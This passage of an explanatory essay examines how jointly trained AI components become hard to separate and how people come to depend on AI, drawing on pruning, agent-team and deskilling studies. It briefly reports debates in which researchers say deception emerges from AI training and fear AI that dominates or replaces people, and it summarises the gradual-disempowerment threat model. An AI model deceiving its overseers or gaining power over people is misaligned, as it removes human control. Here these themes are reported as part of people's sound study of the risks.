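In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tested how accurate a model remained after they removed most of its experts. The model had 128 experts per layer, with eight active at a time. For each subject, they kept only the experts that the model used most. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when they kept a quarter of the experts, and by about 15 when they kept an eighth. The experts had specialised in kinds of words, such as prepositions and proper names, so the model needed most of them for text on any subject.

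They then trained a second model of the same design, except that all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts. Different documents could use different pools. The experts in this model specialised in subjects such as health or politics. The complete model was nearly as good as the ordinary one on most tests. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered performance by about 1 point, and keeping only an eighth lowered it by about 3.

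The experts in both models trained together from the beginning, so joint training alone does not determine how hard a system is to divide. Most of the difference came from a small change in the training rule. Wang and colleagues also removed 32 experts per layer from the second model, trained them separately and put them back. The complete model improved, but it did not match the separate group on the subject that group was trained on.

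A single expert is still useless alone. It has never processed or produced a sentence on its own, so it has no independent function to return to. In this respect it is more like an organ than a cell in a young cluster.

### Replacing an agent or upgrading a model

Teams of language models offer a better comparison, because each member can work alone. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models of different sizes to solve problems by taking turns in a shared conversation. After 20 rounds of tuning, they replaced the smallest with a newer model more than five times its size. The team's score on competition mathematics immediately fell by 18%, then gradually recovered as tuning continued.

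The fall largely disappeared when Xie and colleagues first adjusted the newcomer on 500 samples of the team's conversations, until its messages were statistically close to those of the model it replaced. The other members then kept receiving messages like those they had trained with. The researchers did not report the same replacement in a team that had never trained together, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from joint tuning and how much from the newcomer lacking information about the team's procedures.

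People can create a similar dependence without joint training by adjusting their instructions, or prompts, until one model handles them well. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested such prompts on successive versions of two model families. Results became worse in 22.9% of cases, and large declines were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left unstated. For example, an update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The old version had done this by default, so nobody had needed to ask.

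The prompt also affects how many correct judgements an upgrade loses. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) counted judgements about search results that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. After an upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5, the rate of such losses was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Going back to the older model could lose more correct judgements than the upgrade had.

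Going back to the old model loses more correct judgements than the upgrade did because the new model is better, not because of a ratchet. Suppose the old model gets 70 judgements out of 100 right and the new one gets 85, and the upgrade spoils five that were right before. The new model must then have gained 20. Going back loses those 20 and restores the five, so the old model gets 70 right, as it did before the upgrade.

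### A planner and a checker

A test for type 1 ratcheting would need scores from before and after joint tuning. The example here is a hypothetical system with a planner, which works out the steps of a task, and a checker, which approves each plan or sends it back. *Bridging the Capability Gap* (2025) describes a comparable real system, in which a planner and a model that turns its plans into actions take turns adapting to each other. The numbers below are invented percentages of tasks completed, and the last three columns show possible outcomes of the tuning.

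| Combination | Before tuning | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with its own checker | 60 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Planner alone | 50 | 35 | 50 | 58 |
| Planner with unfamiliar checkers | 60 | 42 | 60 | 68 |
| Checker with unfamiliar planners | 60 | 45 | 60 | 67 |

The planner depends more on its checker in all three outcomes. Without the checker, it used to score 10 points lower, and now it scores 45, 30 or 22 points lower. Only outcome A is type 1 ratcheting, because the planner's score alone has fallen from 50 to 35. In outcome B, the pair has improved and the planner alone performs as well as before. In outcome C, the planner has learned something that helps it with or without the checker.

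The difference matters if the checker uses a lot of computing power. Suppose it doubles the amount needed. Before tuning, the planner alone completes 50 tasks with a given amount of computing power and the pair completes 30, so a developer could save money by dropping the checker. After tuning, the pair completes 40. That is more than the planner completes alone in outcome A, but fewer than the 50 it completes alone in B or the 58 in C.

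The scores with unfamiliar partners help identify the cause. If the planner did worse alone but worked well with any checker, it might have stopped avoiding errors that a checker would catch. In outcome A it also does badly with unfamiliar checkers, which suggests that the pair has developed private conventions.

*OpenForgeRL* resembles outcome C, with a harness in place of the checker. The web agent that moved to a new harness fits the pattern of outcome A only when compared with a model that had already trained in the old harness. The Hanabi agents scored terribly with partners they had not trained with, but they do not fit outcome A because an untrained agent would probably have scored close to zero with anyone. Joint tuning may not even help the pair, since *Planner Matters!* (2026) found that training only the planner worked better than training a planner and an actor with shared parameters.

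Evidence for type 1 ratcheting in current AI systems is therefore limited. Most of these experiments used small models and measured only one round of separation. To find out whether parts become harder to separate over time, researchers could save copies of each part throughout a long period of joint training, then test each copy alone and with parts it was not trained with.

### Ways back that organisms lack

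Even a clear case of type 1 ratcheting would not trap an AI system as it might trap a cell, because developers can store a copy of a model and restore it exactly later. Dollo's law holds in nature because a lineage carries the changes from its past, whereas later training does not alter a stored copy. In the experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, putting the original upper layers back would have repaired the network at once.

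Developers can also train for independence directly, whereas a cell can gain it only if the right mutations arise. To prepare a planner to work alone, a developer can have it practise alone or vary its partners from the start. The relabelled colours in Hanabi and the shared pools of experts show that this can take very little extra work.

Standard interfaces also help, because a new part has less to learn when parts exchange ordinary text or follow a published format. *HarnessNet* (2026) describes a harness tuned around one model and then tried with two others on simulated household tasks. Those two models completed 68.81% and 49.54% of the tasks with the harness, after each had failed most of them without one.

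The main difference is that a separated part need not compete with anything. A revertant cell arises by mutation and multiplies if it succeeds, whereas people decide whether to run a planner without its checker, and they may keep a weaker separate version because it is cheaper or easier to inspect. Companies do compete, but usually with whole products. "Fitness" therefore has no exact counterpart here, and a low score alone is weak evidence about whether a part will remain in use.

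### When the ways back fail

A stored model is useful only while the systems around it remain compatible with it. Sculley and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its product numbers but keeps supplying the old ones to a model that uses them. A year later, someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers. Restoring an earlier copy of the model would not help, because that copy also depends on the old numbers.

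Small changes in the things an AI system relies on can add up until an old version no longer works. Suppose, for illustration, that a system relies on 20 outside things, such as data formats, software libraries and other models, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of changing in a way that breaks the old version. The chance that all 20 still work with it is 36% after one year and 5% after three. Engineers can often repair a break, but they need to know what the old version required. If the people who built it have left and kept poor records, the engineers may still have the file but not know how to run it.

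Other systems may also have adapted to the newer version. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Restoring the old model would then disrupt them just as an upgrade would. Keeping both versions running avoids this, but it costs money and the older one becomes outdated. Keeping old code can also be dangerous: the same article says the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

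A replaced model can influence its successor through the records it leaves. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through a series of related tasks and gave the new model the first model's full history. The new model tended to adopt the first model's ways of searching and checking. When a strong model replaced a weak one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks on average. Replacing the history with summaries raised this to 29.9%, still below the strong model's result when it had done all the earlier tasks itself. A company that restored a stored model but kept the records its successor had written might therefore not get the old behaviour back.

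Retraining is also limited, because it requires suitable data and access to the parts that need to change. A company that rents a model from a supplier may be able to change only its own components. This can be a problem, as in the 2014 experiment, where the new layers could not recover the lost accuracy until the frozen layers were allowed to change too. A common format does not guarantee that parts will work together either, since the web agent failed when fields were reordered. In these cases, whether the parts can separate depends more on who controls the rest of the system, and what they have kept, than on the parts themselves.

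## Human dependence on AI services

People who are part of an AI system can adapt to it, as its other parts do, and then find it hard to manage without it. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. These figures measure how often employees use AI, which is different from how much they depend on it. A clerk who has AI tidy every email would lose a few minutes a day without it, but a clinic that uses AI once a month to read a scan nobody there can interpret would have to stop offering the scan.

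Paul Rainey, who studies bacterial mats, argues that humans and AI could become parts of a new evolutionary individual.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey starts with mobile phones, which already affect whom people meet, what they buy and how they look after their health. If the law required everyone to carry an AI device, and every child to receive one loaded with whatever the parents' devices had learned, children's devices would resemble their parents' devices, just as children resemble their parents. Person-device pairs that did well would leave more pairs like themselves, so natural selection could act on the pair. The law would serve as an ecological scaffold, like the vials that kept the mats apart.

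The AI would depend on people from the start, because only people could copy it to the next device. Rainey expects selection to make people depend on the AI as well, until the two would stay together even without the law.

Rainey supports this with an experiment on two strains of *Pseudomonas* that differed only in colour. His colleagues grew mixed communities in 60 small wells, and every 48 hours they used 30 of these to start the next 60. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the most evenly mixed communities, both strains persisted. An outside rule can therefore keep two partners together even when competition would eliminate one of them. But the experiment did not show that the strains came to need each other, a prediction Rainey bases on models.

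Selection on families would also be very slow. If people with one kind of AI left 10% more descendants per generation than everyone else, they would need about 48 generations, or more than 1,300 years at 28 years per generation, to grow from 1% of the population to half. Rainey points out that AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds at once, so dependence could develop quickly. That is plausible, but the dependence would then come from learning and habit, which do not require selection on pairs.

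*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, extends the idea from personal devices to AI embedded in whole societies. They imagine a future in which AI coordinates information and decisions while people supply energy and reproduction. In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy.

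In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey distinguishes three routes:

- AI systems persist without reproducing, and they influence which people do well. Rainey thinks that today's large language models broadly fit this description.
- AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as lineages of their own, then form partnerships with people, much as bacteria did with insects.
- Parents pass AI on to their children, as in the example of the compulsory device.

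A human-AI combination becomes a new individual only if it reproduces as a unit and passes on its traits. The first route does not meet this condition, no matter how much people rely on the AI, but the other two could.

Companies compete, but they do not normally produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI might change this. If one AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, the owners could copy it to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that were copied most reliably, and companies might keep the employees who followed the AI's routines most closely. Such copying could take months instead of a human generation. However, franchise chains already copy their businesses with manuals and training courses, and nobody has shown that AI makes the copies faithful enough for selection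 to produce cumulative change.

Rainey also warns that the partner that starts a transition need not end up in control of it. People created AI, but if selection acted on humans and AI as a unit, people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

### Objections to the proposal

According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey is setting out how a transition could be recognised, not predicting one. Schönfeldt, who has followed up the 2026 article, finds it still unclear how humans and self-copying AI would come under this kind of selection.

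Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, raises a related objection to the idea that human societies are evolutionary individuals. People in modern societies can hardly live without one another, but this dependence does not make a society an individual, because societies do not produce offspring societies. Nejad Kourki also quotes the biologist Daniel McShea's observation that people specialise mostly through their behaviour and can mostly reverse it. Unlike a worker ant, which cannot become a queen, a surgeon can retrain as a teacher.

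Other critics doubt that AI will evolve by itself. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the systems compete in an open environment. They fear that ecosystem scenarios could lead to AI that replaces or dominates people. According to their research network, HUN-REN, they want people to keep complete control over how AI reproduces.

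The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that today's AI is domesticated. Developers choose which models to keep, and deceiving people does not help a deployed model leave copies, so it has no evolved interests to pursue. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied that deception already emerges from training, and that developers will increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour because they cannot understand the inner workings. Boudry accepts the second point but notes that dog breeders relied on behaviour in the same way for thousands of years.

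Boudry's argument weakens the case for the second route, at least while people control which systems spread. But it does little to rule out human dependence on AI, because people can depend heavily on a species they have domesticated. Maize, for example, cannot scatter its own seeds and would soon disappear without farmers, yet whole countries rely on it for food.

### Dependence without a new individual

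Relying on AI could therefore become hard to undo even if Rainey's condition is never met. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, similarly distinguishes depending on a tool for thinking from forming one mind with it. A driver can come to depend completely on a navigation system, but it remains an outside aid because the two do not share memories and goals. Shi considers such integration unproven for any current AI.

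*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how dependence might become entrenched across a society. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to take account of what people want. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each organisation has an incentive to replace people, and then less need to listen to them. These effects can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can press for laws that favour it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less to fear from dissatisfied citizens.

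This outcome does not require anyone to intend it or any AI to seize power. Going back would be difficult because an organisation that returned the work to people would lose to competitors that did not, like a revertant that can live alone but cannot compete. People could lose influence this way even if they kept all their skills.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations first had to change how they worked. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking it.

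Societies depend on electricity, and almost nobody wants to give it up. They manage the risk of sudden failure with spare capacity, such as hospital generators, so the comparison is reassuring on that point, provided that AI users can keep something equivalent. It is less reassuring about people's influence, because companies and governments still needed human judgement after electricity replaced muscles and steam engines. However, Kulveit and colleagues' argument is still a forecast, and it depends on AI becoming a cheaper substitute for people in most roles. The Gallup figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual adoption, but they are a poor guide to how much work AI could eventually take over, because its abilities are growing much faster than its use at work.

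### Performance after AI is withdrawn

Colonoscopy offers one of the few direct tests of whether people lose skills by using AI. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software marks suspicious spots on their screens. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

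This looks like a loss of skill, but the patients in the two periods may have differed. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether patients in the second period were chosen at random to be examined without AI. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period, so either their searching had become worse or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

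A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often doctors found adenomas in the Polish study and polyps of at least 5 mm in the Norwegian one, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

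| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more with AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after using AI as before. But they were still gaining experience, and an average of 17 months separated the first phase from the last. If that experience would otherwise have improved their results, the lack of change could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

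For the experienced doctors, the trial's results are statistically consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but it doesn't rule out a smaller loss.

The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in Poland may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors would do worse on the first day of an outage but could recover with practice. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same doctors' unassisted work while they still use AI on other patients, and again in the months after they stop.

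### Skills that never form

Experienced doctors learned their skills before AI arrived. Beginners who rely on it may never acquire those skills, so they would have none to regain.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin at Anthropic, tested how using AI affects learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half the programmers, chosen at random, an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

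Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it most of the work usually scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more. People chose their own way of working, though, so the more curious programmers might have scored higher in any case. The experiment was also short, and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the results are only weak evidence of what either group would know after a year in a job.

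In a 2025 experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues avoided self-selection by assigning classes to an ordinary chatbot, a modified one or no AI. Students who practised mathematics with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems during practice than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam that did not allow AI. The modified chatbot gave hints prepared with teachers and withheld the answers. Students who used it did 127% better in practice than those without AI, and about as well in the exam.

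*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern across other experiments but does not conclude that AI is eroding skills at scale. Companies can record how millions of people use AI, but not what those people could do without it. Controlled experiments can measure that, but only in small groups.

Tests that prohibit AI may help fill the gap, since two programmers could submit equally good work online even though only one could have written it alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) linked the practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers to the entry lists of supervised contests. The results are consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to help them practise and excluding those who have it do the work for them.

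AI can also extend what people do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% said they had taken on work that was previously beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills from AI. These findings are self-reported. Work that someone can do only with AI also increases their dependence on it, even if none of their existing skills get worse.

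### Trained people and suppliers

An organisation that wants to stop using AI needs people who can do the work. There may be too few if it stopped hiring beginners years ago, and the shortage can take a long time to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 members, training takes eight years, and 25 people retire and 25 begin training each year. If recruitment stops, membership stays steady for eight years while existing trainees qualify. If the profession resumes recruiting as soon as membership starts to fall, it will still lose 200 members before the first new recruits qualify.

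Fewer people seem to be entering some professions, though AI may not be the reason. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which produced the estimate, attribute the gap to people whom employers never hired, not to layoffs. They name AI only as a possible cause, and the size of the gap depends on whether the pre-pandemic trend would have continued.

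Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. These were expectations, and many respondents may stay. But a field that loses most of a generation also loses the people who would have taught the next one.

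A lost skill may still be recoverable. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material called Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of production in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had left. It did learn to make Fogbank again, but this cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed a warhead programme by about a year.

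Contracts and data formats can also make it hard to leave an AI service. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a maker of coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Anthropic's models. Windsurf bought capacity elsewhere and encouraged customers to use a Google model. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud services to let customers take their data with them and limits the normal notice period for switching to two months. Such rules make people less dependent on one supplier, but not less dependent on AI.

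A second AI supplier may not be available in an emergency. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected some of OpenAI's processors from the network, and ChatGPT failed for many users for much of the day. People could switch to a rival then, but on 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Because these outages lasted only hours, most people could wait, so the outages are little evidence of who could have managed without AI for a month.

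A longer interruption came in spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records of published code to compare programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. However, Italians also began using more tools that bypass internet restrictions, so some programmers may have recovered by regaining access to ChatGPT. People rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023, so a similar block today could have larger effects.

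### Keeping a fallback

A lost skill can return in the next generation, unlike the genes that *Buchnera* has lost. If a person never learns to navigate without a satellite signal, their children still can, as long as someone can teach them or has written the method down. AI may be able to teach a skill that it has replaced, as the Turkish students' results suggest.

People can also anticipate a loss and prepare for it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it obsolete. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the knowledge was still in use.

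Aviation has long experience of keeping up skills that machines have mostly taken over. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The skills people hand over to AI may be more like these mental tasks, because AI mostly takes over thinking.

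Practice seems to help. In a study published in 2016 by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots had to land by hand in a simulator. Pilots on short routes, who make many more landings, generally flew more accurately than those on long routes. The researchers did not assign pilots to routes, so other differences might have contributed. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise manually flown departures and arrivals in simulators.

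Pilots can make mistakes in a simulator without endangering passengers, but people in many other professions would have to practise on real work. If the less experienced Norwegian doctors did one examination in ten without AI, they would miss polyps in just under one extra patient per 100 overall, judging by the difference between their first two phases. Nobody knows whether that would be enough practice. After AI was introduced in the Polish centres, doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. If their skills really declined, even that much practice did not prevent it.

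A fallback also costs money even in years when nobody needs it, and a company that pays for one may lose business to competitors that don't. An industry-wide rule removes this disadvantage, as in aviation, where every US airline has to provide the simulator training. Such a rule is harder to arrange between countries. It would also do little about the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a government could keep enough trained people for emergencies and still need very few of them the rest of the time.
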